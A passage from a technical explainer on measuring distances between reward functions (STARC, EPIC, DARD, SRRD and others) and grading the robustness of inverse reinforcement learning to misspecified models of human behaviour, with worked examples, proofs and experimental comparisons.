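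Someone who is sure to find and follow the optimal policy would lose nothing by using (1, 0.9, 0), so the OPT verdict is right for her. But an optimiser that stops early, or that has to choose from a limited set of policies, may have to compare two imperfect ones. Soundness protects against all of these cases, but it results in a large distance between two reward functions that agree on which policy is best.

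### Why the distance bounds regret

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is both sound and complete. For the standard version, the proof of soundness is short. The two standardised reward functions are 2d apart, so the reward for any one step differs by at most 2d. Adding up the differences over time, with discounting, shows that the return of any policy differs by at most

2d · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2d/(1 − γ).

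Suppose π₂ has at least as high a return as π₁ under the standardised R₂. Each policy's return under the standardised R₁ differs from its return under the standardised R₂ by at most 2d/(1 − γ). Switching from π₁ to π₂ therefore loses at most twice that, or 4d/(1 − γ), under the standardised R₁.

To return to the original rewards, we undo the standardisation. Shaping doesn't change the difference between two policies' returns, so we only need to undo the division by the norm, which multiplies the loss by ‖c(R₁)‖. We can then replace this norm with the range of J₁, because both are norms on the canonical forms and any two norms on a finite-dimensional space are within constant factors of each other. If K is the largest possible ratio of ‖c(R)‖ to the range of J, the metric is sound with U = 4K/(1 − γ).

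Completeness is harder to prove. J is linear in a policy's list of discounted step counts, which can vary in only six independent directions for the commuter and two in the three-action process. The smallest-norm canonical form is the part of the reward function that lies in those directions. So if two canonical forms point in different directions, the agent can change her policy to lower J₁ without changing J₂.

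How far she can move depends on the environment. The set of all possible lists contains a ball, so she can always move at least the ball's diameter. A move of that length lowers J₁ by the diameter times ‖c(R₁)‖ times sin θ. If θ is more than 90 degrees, she can move directly against c(R₁), which lowers J₁ even more and raises J₂. In both cases, the loss is at least a constant times the distance. The constant is small if the ball is small, which happens when her actions have little influence on what happens to her.

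For the three-action process, the best constants are exactly 1 and 4/√3, or about 2.31. As long as the true reward function is not trivial, the worst-case regret is between 1 and 4/√3 times the distance. The ratios in the table are 2.2, 1.96 and 1. The general proof gives U = 3.27 here, so its upper bound is somewhat loose even in the simplest case.

### Uniqueness up to constants

The definition of a STARC metric involves several arbitrary choices, but soundness and completeness leave little room for them to matter. Suppose d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, with constants L₁, U₁ and L₂, U₂. If R₁ is not trivial, completeness of d₁ and soundness of d₂ put the worst-case regret between two bounds:

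L₁ · d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ · d₂(R₁, R₂).

So d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Exchanging the roles of the two distances shows that d₂ is at most U₁/L₂ times d₁. If R₁ is trivial and R₂ is not, we can swap the two reward functions, because a pseudometric is symmetric. If both are trivial, both distances are zero. The two distances are therefore bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other.

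Any future distance will therefore either agree with STARC up to constants or fail to be sound or complete. Skalse and colleagues call this "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between reward functions. This answer is relative to their definition of regret, which counts every pair of policies and which they describe as fairly strong. A definition that counted only optimal policies, or only likely choices, could lead to a more permissive distance, and the uniqueness result would not apply to it.

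Metrics that agree up to constants can also disagree about particular cases. In the three-action process, if we use value-adjusted levelling with a policy that always takes the first action, the canonical form subtracts the first reward instead of the mean. The distances in the table change from 0.045, 0.46 and 1 to 0.026, 0.34 and 1, so they stay in the same order and are broadly similar.

But now suppose the true rewards are (1, 0.5, 0) and two inferred reward functions are (1, 0.95, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The first is slightly better, with a worst-case regret of 45 per cent compared with 50 per cent for the second. Subtracting the mean ranks them in the same order, with distances of 0.24 and 0.26, but subtracting the first reward reverses the order, with distances of 0.21 and 0.16. If a sequence of reward functions approaches the true one under one STARC metric, it does so under all of them,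 but different STARC metrics can rank two imperfect reward functions differently. A theorem about small errors can therefore use any STARC metric, but comparing two learned reward functions requires a more careful choice.

### What the distance and its constants depend on

Like the OPT and ORD partitions, the distance depends on the transition function and the discount rate. Suppose we shape the commuter's true rewards at a discount rate of 0.89, with a potential of 400 on the platform. The distance between the shaped and original rewards is 0 if she discounts at 0.89, but about 0.023 if she discounts at 0.9. The starting state does not affect the distance if she can reach every state. It does affect the range of returns, and therefore the constants U and L.

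Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on the transition function a serious limitation. Value-adjusted levelling needs only samples, and anyone who plans to use a reward function in a new environment can measure the distance there. EPIC, an earlier distance, does not depend on the transition function but has weaker guarantees.

Skalse and Abate also describe a stricter equivalence that does not involve a transition function. It requires two reward functions to rank all probability distributions over trajectories the same way, including distributions that no policy could produce. They prove that this holds exactly when the two reward functions differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. The equivalence still depends on the discount rate, because potential shaping does. But behaviour in one environment does not provide enough information to guarantee this equivalence, which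 makes it of little use as a standard for IRL.

The constants are a bigger problem for interpreting a particular distance. The theorems guarantee that U and L exist in each environment, but not that they are close to each other or to 1. The constants can also vary between environments. In the commuter's process, the learner inferred the reward function R_h when it mistook her causal-entropy behaviour for Boltzmann behaviour. R_h has a worst-case regret of 4.6 per cent, but its distance from her true rewards is only about 0.006, so the regret is almost eight times the distance. In the three-action process, the regret can never be more than 2.31 times the distance.

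The difference comes from the blunders on the platform. Their penalties are so large that the platform accounts for 99 per cent of the squared norm of her canonical rewards, and an error in the value of changing trains adds little to the distance. But she reaches the platform on at most a quarter of her journeys, so the blunders affect her returns much less than they affect the norm. A distance of 0.006 in one environment can therefore allow a larger proportional loss than a distance of 0.015 in another, and no single threshold marks an inferred reward function as safe in every environment.

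## Other reward distances and how they compare in tests

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) is older than STARC and does not use a transition function. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed it because the usual test of a learned reward function, training a policy on it and watching the result, covers only one environment. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward function ranks A first, C second and B third, an agent trained on it still goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, although the user prefers B.

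### How EPIC works

The first step removes potential shaping. We choose a distribution over states and another over actions, such as uniform ones. Let m(s) be the average reward for a step that starts in s, with the action and the next state drawn independently from these distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m(s) over states. The canonical reward is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄.

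Shaping with a potential Φ changes m(s) by −Φ(s) plus a constant, so the terms in m cancel the shaping. The formula needs no transition function because it draws next states regardless of whether the step is possible.

In the commuter example, suppose the distributions are uniform and every impossible step has a reward of 0. Then m is 2 at home, −4 on the platform and 0 at the office, and m̄ is −2/3. The canonical reward for taking the direct train to the office is 6 + 0 − 2 + 0.6 = 4.6.

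The second step draws steps from a coverage distribution and calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

Positive scaling does not change correlation, so EPIC needs no separate step to normalise scale. The distance is 0 when ρ is 1, about 0.71 when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is −1. Skalse and colleagues show that this equals half a weighted Euclidean distance between normalised canonical rewards, provided both steps use the same distributions. EPIC therefore has nearly the same structure as the standard STARC metric. The important difference is that EPIC's canonical form does not remove S'-redistribution.

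Gleave and colleagues proved a bound on regret. Let π₁ and π₂ be optimal policies for R₁ and R₂. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ 16K‖R₁‖ · D(R₁, R₂)/(1 − γ).

K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. At every point in time, K times the coverage probability of a step must be at least the step's probability under each policy. With uniform coverage of the commuter's 27 possible combinations, K can be as high as 27, which makes 16K/(1 − γ) equal to 4,320. Since her best and worst policies differ by only 5.4, the bound is uninformative for her unless the distance is tiny. But it guarantees that regret goes to zero as the distance does, and it holds for any transition function and any starting state that the coverage distribution allows for.

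### The case against EPIC

Suppose one reward function gives the commuter 108 for making her connection and −300 for missing it, and another gives her −92 and 300. Her other rewards stay the same. With a 0.75 chance of making the connection, both pairs average 6, as do her true rewards of 8 and 0. The two reward functions therefore give every policy the same expected return, so their STARC distance is 0, but their EPIC distance with uniform distributions is 0.996.

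We can make the EPIC distance as close to 1 as we like. The two reward functions above are R + 100Z and R − 100Z, where Z gives 1 for making the connection, −3 for missing it and 0 for everything else. Every action has zero expected reward under Z, but Z's canonical form under EPIC is not zero. If we replace 100 with larger and larger numbers, the Z terms dominate both canonical forms with opposite signs, and the correlation approaches −1. A Z like this exists in every environment with at least two states. Restricting the coverage distribution to realistic steps would not help, because making the connection and missing it both happen in the environment.

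This matters for IRL because a Boltzmann agent, a causal-entropy agent and an optimal agent each behave identically under both reward functions. Even a learner with the correct model may infer one when the other is true. So a guarantee that the inferred reward function lies within EPIC distance ε of the true one fails for every ε below 1. At ε = 1 the guarantee is trivial, because EPIC distance never exceeds 1. Skalse and Abate advise against using EPIC to analyse misspecification.

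EPIC distances can also be far too small. R + 100Z and −R + 100Z rank all policies in opposite orders, but their EPIC distance is 0.09, and larger multiples of Z bring it down towards 0. EPIC is therefore unsound as well as incomplete, and Skalse and colleagues prove that it is unsound in every environment. They also extend the bound by Gleave and colleagues from optimal policies to all pairs of policies. The two results are compatible because the bound is proportional to the norm of R₁. Adding multiples of Z increases the norm without limit, while the gap between the commuter's best and worst policies stays at 5.4.

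### Why independence from the environment can matter

Gleave and colleagues have a good reply to part of this. They deliberately include impossible steps because those steps may become possible where someone later uses the reward function. If the timetable changed and the commuter made her connection only half the time, changing trains would be worth −94.2 under R + 100Z, 105.8 under R − 100Z, and 5.8 under her true rewards, slightly less than the direct train. The two reward functions that were interchangeable would then lead to opposite choices, so a distance of 0.996 is a reasonable warning.

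A similar example uses a three-by-three grid. Two reward functions have the same optimal policy if the agent always moves where it intends to, but different optimal policies if it sometimes slips, because only one of them has a steep penalty beside the shortest path. Training a policy on the non-slippery grid could make the two reward functions look equivalent, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

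The choice therefore depends on whether the user knows the new environment or can sample from it. If so, she can compute a STARC metric there. If not, EPIC addresses a question that a STARC metric for the old environment leaves open. EPIC is still unsuitable as a standard for IRL in a single environment, because the agent's behaviour there contains no information about which multiple of Z is right. Uncertainty about the new environment also doesn't justify every large EPIC distance. Skalse and colleagues prove that some pairs of reward functions have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically under every transition function.

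Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because where all policies earn the same return, regret is zero whatever the reward functions are.

### DARD and what it does not prove

Impossible steps cause a practical problem too. A neural network trained on a home robot's experience has never encountered a step in which the robot teleports across the room, so its output for that step is arbitrary. EPIC averages over such outputs. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) to avoid this. It keeps the Pearson distance but changes the canonical form to

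C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'') ],

where S' is a random next state from s and S'' is a random next state from s', both drawn from a transition model. Most of the steps in the formula are now possible. The exception is the last term, which pairs S' with a state that follows s', so the step between them may never occur.

Wulfe and colleagues proved that DARD is a pseudometric and that potential shaping does not affect it, but they did not prove a regret bound. Skalse and colleagues add that the last term depends on both s and s' in a way that no shaping term can, so a reward function and its DARD form may rank policies differently. They also give an environment where DARD is incomplete. In it, an agent moves around a ring of three states regardless of its actions. Two reward functions that give 0 for every possible step but differ on impossible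 ones rank policies identically, yet the DARD distance between them is positive.

DARD does not remove S'-redistribution either. In the example with the connection, the DARD distance between R + cZ and R − cZ again approaches 1 as c grows.

### Do the distances predict regret?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured the distance from the true reward function to four learned ones, then trained policies on each with nine random seeds. The two reward functions learned from reward labels and from comparisons between trajectories were 0.036 and 0.069 from the true one, and their policies had returns of about −5.5, against −5.2 for policies trained on the true rewards. The two learned by adversarial IRL were 0.57 and 0.78 away, and their policies had returns of −27 and −31. The pattern held when the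 researchers moved the wall. EPIC distance therefore separated the good reward functions from the bad ones, but four learned reward functions are too few to show whether smaller differences in distance predict differences in return.

In the same experiment, the measured distance depended heavily on the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with a false goal in a part of the maze that agents rarely visit. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 with steps from a random policy and almost zero with steps from an expert, but policies trained on it earned −30. With a mixture of the two, the distance rose to 0.40. They recommend a coverage distribution that includes as many plausible steps as possible.

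Wulfe and colleagues compared DARD with EPIC in two simulated tasks, averaging over five seeds. In Reacher, where a jointed arm moves to a target, a reward function learned from labels led to a return of 82, and one learned from preferences led to only 33. With steps from a random policy, EPIC gave the better reward function a slightly larger distance from the true reward, at 0.182 against 0.165. DARD ranked them correctly, at 0.050 and 0.064, though the gap is small for such a large difference in return. In the other task, where an agent steers around bouncing balls, EPIC gave a distance of 0.69 to a learned reward function that trained very good policies, while DARD gave 0.028. The researchers had chosen the network's inputs in this task to make errors on impossible steps likely, so the result demonstrates the problem more than it measures how often it occurs. They also found that DARD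 becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby steps have similar rewards, as in robotics with short time steps.

The largest comparison is by Skalse and colleagues. They generated random decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and a discount rate of 0.95, and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions using 223 measures. Regret in these tests covered only optimal policies, a narrower definition than the one in their theorems.

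| Distance | Uses the transition function | Removes S'-redistribution | Proven bounds on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | No | Upper, relative to the norm of the rewards | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | No | None | 0.782 |
| STARC with value-adjusted levelling | Yes, but samples are enough | Yes | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns | 0.856 |

All three correlations use Euclidean norms. Using sums of absolute values instead raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The choice of norm could matter far more than the choice of canonical form, since one combination of norms reduced the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. When both used the same combination, value-adjusted levelling beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of 42 cases. A variant that removes only shaping did about as well when the norm weighted each step by its probability, which suggests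 that much of STARC's advantage comes from ignoring steps that never or rarely happen.

STARC did less well when Skalse and colleagues estimated it by sampling. In Reacher, they estimated a distance of 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 2, between the true reward function and a shaped version of it, when the correct distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the negated true reward function. The order was right, and they think noise inflated the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values. But Wulfe and colleagues had used both EPIC and DARD to measure the distance to a shaped reward function in their version of Reacher, and both gave 0.00. The two tests used different shaping, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the best distance in theory may not be the best one to estimate from a limited sample.

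### Distances for sparse data

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, studied what happens when the data include only a few of the possible steps. In an example with eight states, they added random shaping to a constant reward 1,000 times and calculated EPIC's canonical reward for one step, which should have been the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 when the data included every step, 2.84 when a third were missing and 7.36 when about 77 per cent were missing.

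Nyanhongo and colleagues' alternative, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), has eight terms in its canonical form, while EPIC and DARD have four. The extra terms cancel leftover shaping using steps that are likely to be in the data. They proved an upper bound on the relative error from leftover shaping that is one third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, assuming that the data include nearly all the steps that follow the environment's normal dynamics. Some of this advantage comes from their definition of relative error, which divides by the number of terms.

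The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 grids, averaged over 200 trials, SRRD needed less data than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped versions of the same reward function. The researchers also used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, in seven domains ranging from simple grids to StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. However, identifying agents is a different task from predicting regret. The researchers also left out STARC because estimating a value function takes too much computation. STARC needs the value of only one fixed policy, which is usually easier to find than an optimal policy but still takes more computation than averaging rewards.

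### Ranking trajectories instead of comparing rewards

All these distances compare a learned reward function with a known one, and outside benchmarks nobody has the true rewards written down. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, compare a reward function with a person's judgements instead. The person says which of two trajectories, or two distributions over trajectories, is better. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

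(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way and Q the number they rank in opposite ways. X₀ counts pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ pairs tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the coefficient raised the rate at which they picked reward functions that trained good policies by 41 per cent. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to evaluate learned rewards in environments where training a policy would be too expensive.

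S'-redistribution can change the coefficient, while potential shaping does not if all trajectories start in the same way. Under R, the commuter's three most sensible journeys are making the connection (worth 8), taking the direct train (6), and missing the connection and waiting (3.6). Under R − 100Z they are worth −92, 6 and 303.6, so the coefficient between the two rewards is −1, even though both rewards rank all policies identically. Asking her to compare policies instead of single journeys would give a coefficient of 1, but people may find policies harder to judge because their outcomes are uncertain.

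### Distance and training success

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a test in which EPIC did not predict performance. Four automated methods used language models to write and revise reward functions for simulated robots, over five rounds with ten seeds each. On ten manipulation tasks, EPIC distances to the benchmark's reward function were about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But the rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on those tasks and +0.08 on four others (three locomotion tasks and one reaching task). Revising the rewards improved the policies but generally did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

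This does not contradict the regret bound, which applies to optimal policies, because these policies had only limited training. The benchmark score also measured success separately from the return under the benchmark's reward function. And the researchers took their steps from competent policies, the kind of narrow coverage that hid the false goal in PointMaze. Still, people who design rewards usually train policies this way, and here a small EPIC distance did not predict which reward function would work best.

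Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measures how far such a reward model is from a much larger one that stands in for human judges. It standardises both sets of scores and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions. When applied to scores alone, this kind of distance ignores which answer received which score. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would also leave every preference between answers to the same prompt unchanged, but standardising all the scores together removes only one constant shared by all prompts.

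More often, developers report accuracy, which is how often a reward model picks the better answer. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its accuracy benchmark roughly indicated which reward models would lead to poor training results, but all models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to similarly good results. Performance fell sharply when the reward model and the language model had different base models, or when their training prompts came from different sources.

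*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found in experiments that a perfectly accurate reward model trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model less well than some less accurate reward models did. The perfectly accurate one gave nearly the same score to most of the language model's answers, and the training algorithm made slow progress because it learns from differences between scores. Dividing the true rewards by a thousand shrinks those differences in the same way, but EPIC, DARD, SRRD and STARC would each still give a distance of 0 between the original and divided rewards, because they all ignore scale.

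## Robustness up to an error of ε

With a distance between reward functions, we can grade robustness by changing two of the four conditions for P-robustness. Skalse and Abate require two reward functions to be at most ε apart under a chosen pseudometric d, rather than in the same class as the binary definition requires. A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets all four conditions in the right-hand column.

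| Condition | P-robust | ε-robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are in the same class | If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε |
| 2 | f can produce every policy that g can | The same |
| 3 | If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are in the same class | If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε |
| 4 | f and g are different functions | The same |

Condition 1 now guarantees that any R_h the learner settles on lies within ε of the true reward function R*. Condition 3 guarantees the same when the learner's model is correct.

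Suppose the distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they are in the same class of P. A distance is never negative, so the two columns match at ε = 0, and 0-robustness is P-robustness. A STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies identically, so 0-robustness under STARC is ORD-robustness. The earlier positive results therefore carry over, and a Boltzmann learner with the wrong β and a causal-entropy learner with the wrong α are both 0-robust.

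OPT has no counterpart of this kind, because reward functions with the same optimal policies can be far apart under STARC. With a distance that is 0 within an OPT class and 1 between classes, robustness up to any ε below 1 would be equivalent to robustness under the binary definition.

If f is ε-robust to g, it is also robust to g for any larger ε. So for any f and g that meet conditions 2 and 4, there is a smallest ε for which f is robust to g, and under STARC this ε is at most 1. This smallest value replaces the yes-or-no judgment of robustness.

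### The exact characterisation

The composition lemma has a graded version, which needs one assumption: f never gives the same policy to two reward functions that are a positive distance apart. Under this assumption, f is ε-robust to g if and only if f and g differ and there is a transformation t such that, for every R,

g(R) = f(t(R)) and d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε.

The proof follows that of the composition lemma. If f is ε-robust to g, the same construction gives a t with g = f∘t, and condition 1 now implies that t(R) and R are at most ε apart. This half of the proof does not use the assumption.

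For the other direction, suppose there is such a t. Condition 2 holds as before, and condition 3 follows from the assumption. For condition 1, suppose f(R₁) = g(R₂) = f(t(R₂)). By the assumption, R₁ and t(R₂) are at distance zero, so the triangle inequality gives

d(R₁, R₂) ≤ d(R₁, t(R₂)) + d(t(R₂), R₂) ≤ 0 + ε = ε.

In the binary proof, class membership carried over unchanged along the same chain, but here the distances add up. If f could confuse reward functions that were ε apart, the first term could also be ε, and the proof would guarantee only an error of at most 2ε. The assumption therefore requires that any reward functions f confuses be at distance zero from each other.

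The theorem holds for any pseudometric that satisfies the assumption. It also holds if we know that the true reward function belongs to some restricted set, as long as t maps every reward function in that set to a reward function in the same set.

It also gives a way to calculate the smallest tolerable ε. For each reward function R, we find a reward function t(R) that would lead the assumed model to predict the agent's actual behaviour, and measure its distance from R. The smallest ε is the largest of these distances over all R (strictly, their least upper bound). If several reward functions could serve as t(R), we can use any of them, because the distance between any two is zero.

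### The transformations that STARC allows

To apply the theorem under the standard STARC metric, we need to know which transformations move no reward function by more than ε. The metric compares the directions of two canonical forms, so this depends on how much a transformation can change the direction of a reward function's canonical form.

Since the distance is sin(θ/2) for canonical forms at an angle θ, a distance of ε corresponds to

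θ = 2 arcsin ε.

If a ray from the origin makes an angle θ of less than 90 degrees with a canonical form of length L, the nearest point on the ray is L sin θ from the canonical form. The shortest move that turns the canonical form by θ therefore has this length.

This leads to the description in Skalse and Abate's longer 2024 paper. For ε below 0.5, a transformation keeps every reward function within ε of where it started if and only if it consists of three stages. It begins and ends with any combination of potential shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling. Between them comes a single move t₂ that can change the policy order, with

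‖R − t₂(R)‖ ≤ ‖c(R)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε).

Here c(R) is the canonical form of the reward function at the start of the move. The outer stages can be as large as we like because they do not affect the policy order. The middle move may also include some shaping or redistribution, because projecting a move onto the space of canonical forms never lengthens it. The transformation can treat each reward function differently and does not have to be continuous.

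The limit of 0.5 is the distance between a trivial reward function and any non-trivial one. Below that limit, a transformation must keep trivial reward functions trivial and non-trivial ones non-trivial, so the angle is defined whenever we need it. Skalse and Abate say removing the limit would be straightforward but tedious.

For ε = 0.1, the angle is 11.5 degrees and the bound is 0.199, so the middle move can be up to about a fifth as long as the canonical form. Suppose the true rewards in the process with one state and three actions are (1, 0, 0). Raising the second reward from 0 to 0.21 turns the canonical form by almost exactly 11.5 degrees.

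The preprint of Skalse and Abate's 2024 conference paper mistakenly gives a different bound, sin(2 arcsin(ε/2)). Its proof assumes that the two standardised reward functions are ε apart, but the metric is half the distance between them, so they can be 2ε apart. The longer paper and Skalse's doctoral thesis both give sin(2 arcsin ε).

For ε = 0.1, the preprint's formula gives 0.0999, about half the correct value. The formula describes the transformations that stay within ε/2, so it is too strict. For example, the rewards (1, 0.2, 0) are 0.095 away from (1, 0, 0) and should be allowed at ε = 0.1, but the bound excludes them. The error also affects the corollary about Boltzmann and causal-entropy learners, but not the general theorem, which does not use the formula.

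### Boltzmann and causal-entropy learners

Both noisy models satisfy the theorem's assumption under STARC, because each determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. Each model f is therefore ε-robust to an agent g if and only if g differs from f and g = f∘t for some transformation t described above.

For a Boltzmann learner, we can write t explicitly. If the agent's policy is π, one reward function that fits it is

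t(R)(s, a, s') = (1/β) · ( log π(a | s) − max over a' of log π(a' | s) ).

The best action in each state has reward 0 and the others have negative reward, so the optimal value of every state is 0 and the Q-values equal the rewards. Applying the Boltzmann formula to these Q-values then gives π.

We can now grade errors that count the same under the binary definition. Suppose the commuter has β = 0.99 on the platform and β = 1 elsewhere, while the learner assumes β = 1 everywhere. The learner then infers gaps on the platform that are 1 per cent too small, and the largest resulting distance, over all the reward functions the commuter could have in this process, is about 0.003. This distance is about 0.2 if the commuter has β = 0.5 on the platform, and 1 if she behaves like a Boltzmann agent with every reward negated. The Boltzmann model is not ORD-robust to any of these three agents, but the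 smallest tolerable ε is different for each.

The graded definition also gives a different result when a Boltzmann learner observes a causal-entropy agent. The Boltzmann model is neither OPT-robust nor ORD-robust to such agents, but in the commuter's process it is ε-robust to them for every ε of at least 0.085.

The distance stays limited because the two models differ only in the values they assign to states. For a causal-entropy agent, α log π(a | s) is a reward function that differs from R only by shaping and redistribution. Up to scale, the Boltzmann learner infers the same function plus a constant for each state, chosen so that the best action gets a reward of zero. If actions had no influence on the next state, adding these constants would be a form of potential shaping and do no harm. But the commuter's actions do have some influence, because changing trains can take her to the platform.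 The constants therefore distort the value of changing trains relative to her other options.

However, an ε of 0.085 is not necessarily safe. With the commuter's original rewards and α = 1, the inferred reward function was only 0.006 from the true one. Dividing all her rewards by 100 leaves her policy order unchanged but makes the bonus for randomness matter much more. She then takes the direct train 33.8 per cent of the time, cycles 33.2 per cent and changes trains only 33.0 per cent, because she is now likely to make a mistake if she ends up on the platform. The Boltzmann learner infers that changing trains is the worst of the three, although it is the best if she waits sensibly after a missed connection.

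The distance between the inferred and true rewards is then about 0.08, but the learner ranks always cycling above always changing trains and waiting when necessary. On the original scale, that mistake loses her 2.9 out of a range of 5.4, or 54 per cent. The constants in the regret bounds vary by environment, so how reassuring a small ε is depends on the constant.

### Why optimality fails

The optimality model does not satisfy the theorem's assumption, because it gives the same prediction for reward functions that are far apart. To measure this ambiguity, Skalse and Abate define the diameter of a set of reward functions as the largest distance between any two of them (or the least upper bound, if there is no largest). A behavioural model divides reward functions into sets, giving the same prediction for every reward function in a set. The *upper diameter* of the model's ambiguity is the largest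 diameter among these sets, and the *lower diameter* is the smallest.

Condition 3 requires the upper diameter of f to be at most ε. It does not involve g, so if f fails it, f is not ε-robust to any agent. For the Boltzmann and causal-entropy models, both diameters are zero under any sound and complete distance.

For optimality, the lower diameter is zero. For example, if every action is optimal in every state, the reward function must be trivial, and all trivial reward functions are at distance zero from each other. But the upper diameter, E, is positive unless there is only one state and two actions, in which case knowing which action is better, or that they are equally good, determines the whole policy order. Whenever E is positive, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything for any ε below E.

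Skalse and Abate do not calculate E, which they say would be difficult to do exactly, but they expect it to be quite large in most cases. We can calculate it for the three-action process. The rewards (1, 0.99, 0) and (1, 0, 0.99) both make the first action the only optimal one, but they rank the other two in opposite orders. Their canonical forms are 119 degrees apart, and their distance is 0.86. As we raise 0.99 towards 1, the angle approaches 120 degrees and the distance approaches √3/2. Two reward functions with the same single best action can never be further apart than this, so E is √3/2, or about 0.87.

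Condition 3 no longer rules out robustness when ε is at least 0.87, but robustness up to such a large error is a very weak guarantee. It allows reward functions that mostly disagree with the true one. An algorithm that ignored the agent and always returned a reward of zero would never be more than 0.5 from the true reward.

Optimality fails the graded test, as it fails ORD-robustness, because even a learner with the correct model can infer a reward function that is far from the true one. That learner still identifies the optimal policies, so the failure matters to someone who also needs to compare other policies.

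### Checking a particular human bias

The theorem gives an exact condition, but not an easy way to test whether a learner can tolerate a given human bias. Skalse and Abate themselves call the result for the two noisy models "rather opaque". For a Boltzmann learner, t(R) and its distance from R are easy to calculate for one reward function, but the largest distance over all reward functions is hard to find. The commuter's canonical forms have six dimensions, but those of a process with |S| states and |A| actions have |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, which is 9,000 for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

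The test also requires a complete model of the bias. Knowing that people tend to stick with a familiar option is not enough to predict what someone would do under every reward function. Even for one reward function, several policies may fit this tendency. In that case, Skalse and Abate suggest considering every function g that picks one of the fitting policies for each reward function, and requiring f to be robust to all of these functions.

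Leaving out details about the bias can change whether the learner counts as robust. Suppose a person in the three-action process follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, except that, out of habit, she treats the first action as slightly better than it is. When her true rewards are (1, 0, 0), she behaves as if they were (1.1, 0, 0). A learner that does not model the habit infers the inflated reward.

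One possible model is that the habit is always worth 0.1. If her true rewards are (−0.05, 0, 0), she then acts as if they were (0.05, 0, 0), and the learner ranks all policies in reverse. The distance is 1, so the Boltzmann model is not ε-robust to this habit for any ε below 1. A weaker habit would not help, because it could still reverse sufficiently small rewards.

The strength of the habit could instead be proportional to the length of the canonical form, so that the habit is weaker when less is at stake. It then always moves the canonical form by a tenth of its length, which turns it by at most 5.7 degrees. The Boltzmann model is ε-robust to this version of the habit for every ε of at least about 0.05.

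Both versions predict the same behaviour when the rewards are (1, 0, 0). An experimenter who observed people only under those rewards could measure the habit perfectly and still not know whether the smallest tolerable ε was 0.05 or 1.

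## What is lost in moving from equivalence to distance

If R₁ is in the same class as R₂, and R₂ is in the same class as R₃, then R₁ is in the same class as R₃. Closeness is not transitive in this way, because R₁ can be within ε of R₂, and R₂ within ε of R₃, while R₁ and R₃ are as much as 2ε apart. Many proofs about P-robustness link reward functions in chains like this, so they fail or give weaker results for ε-robustness.

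Choosing a better distance would not make "within ε" transitive. In the process with one state and three actions, the standardised forms of the non-trivial reward functions form a circle. We can walk around it from (1, 0, 0) to (−1, 0, 0), which ranks all policies in reverse, in steps as short as we like. If "within ε" were transitive for some ε below 1, the two ends of the walk would be within ε of each other, but the STARC distance between them is 1. Any other sound and complete distance stays within constant factors of STARC, so short steps under STARC are also short under that distance, and the same argument applies. The only exceptions are processes too simple to allow such a walk, such as one with a single state and two actions.

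In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate proved five general results about P-robustness and checked which of them hold for ε-robustness. In the table, a model "confuses" two reward functions if it maps both to the same policy.

| Result for P-robustness | What holds for ε-robustness |
|---|---|
| If f is robust to g, then g confuses only reward functions in the same class | g may confuse reward functions up to 2ε apart |
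| If f is robust to g, and both have the same set of possible policies, then g is robust to f | g may be robust to f only up to 2ε |
| If f meets condition 3, it is robust to any different model f∘t where t keeps every reward function in its class | f may be robust to f∘t only up to 2ε |
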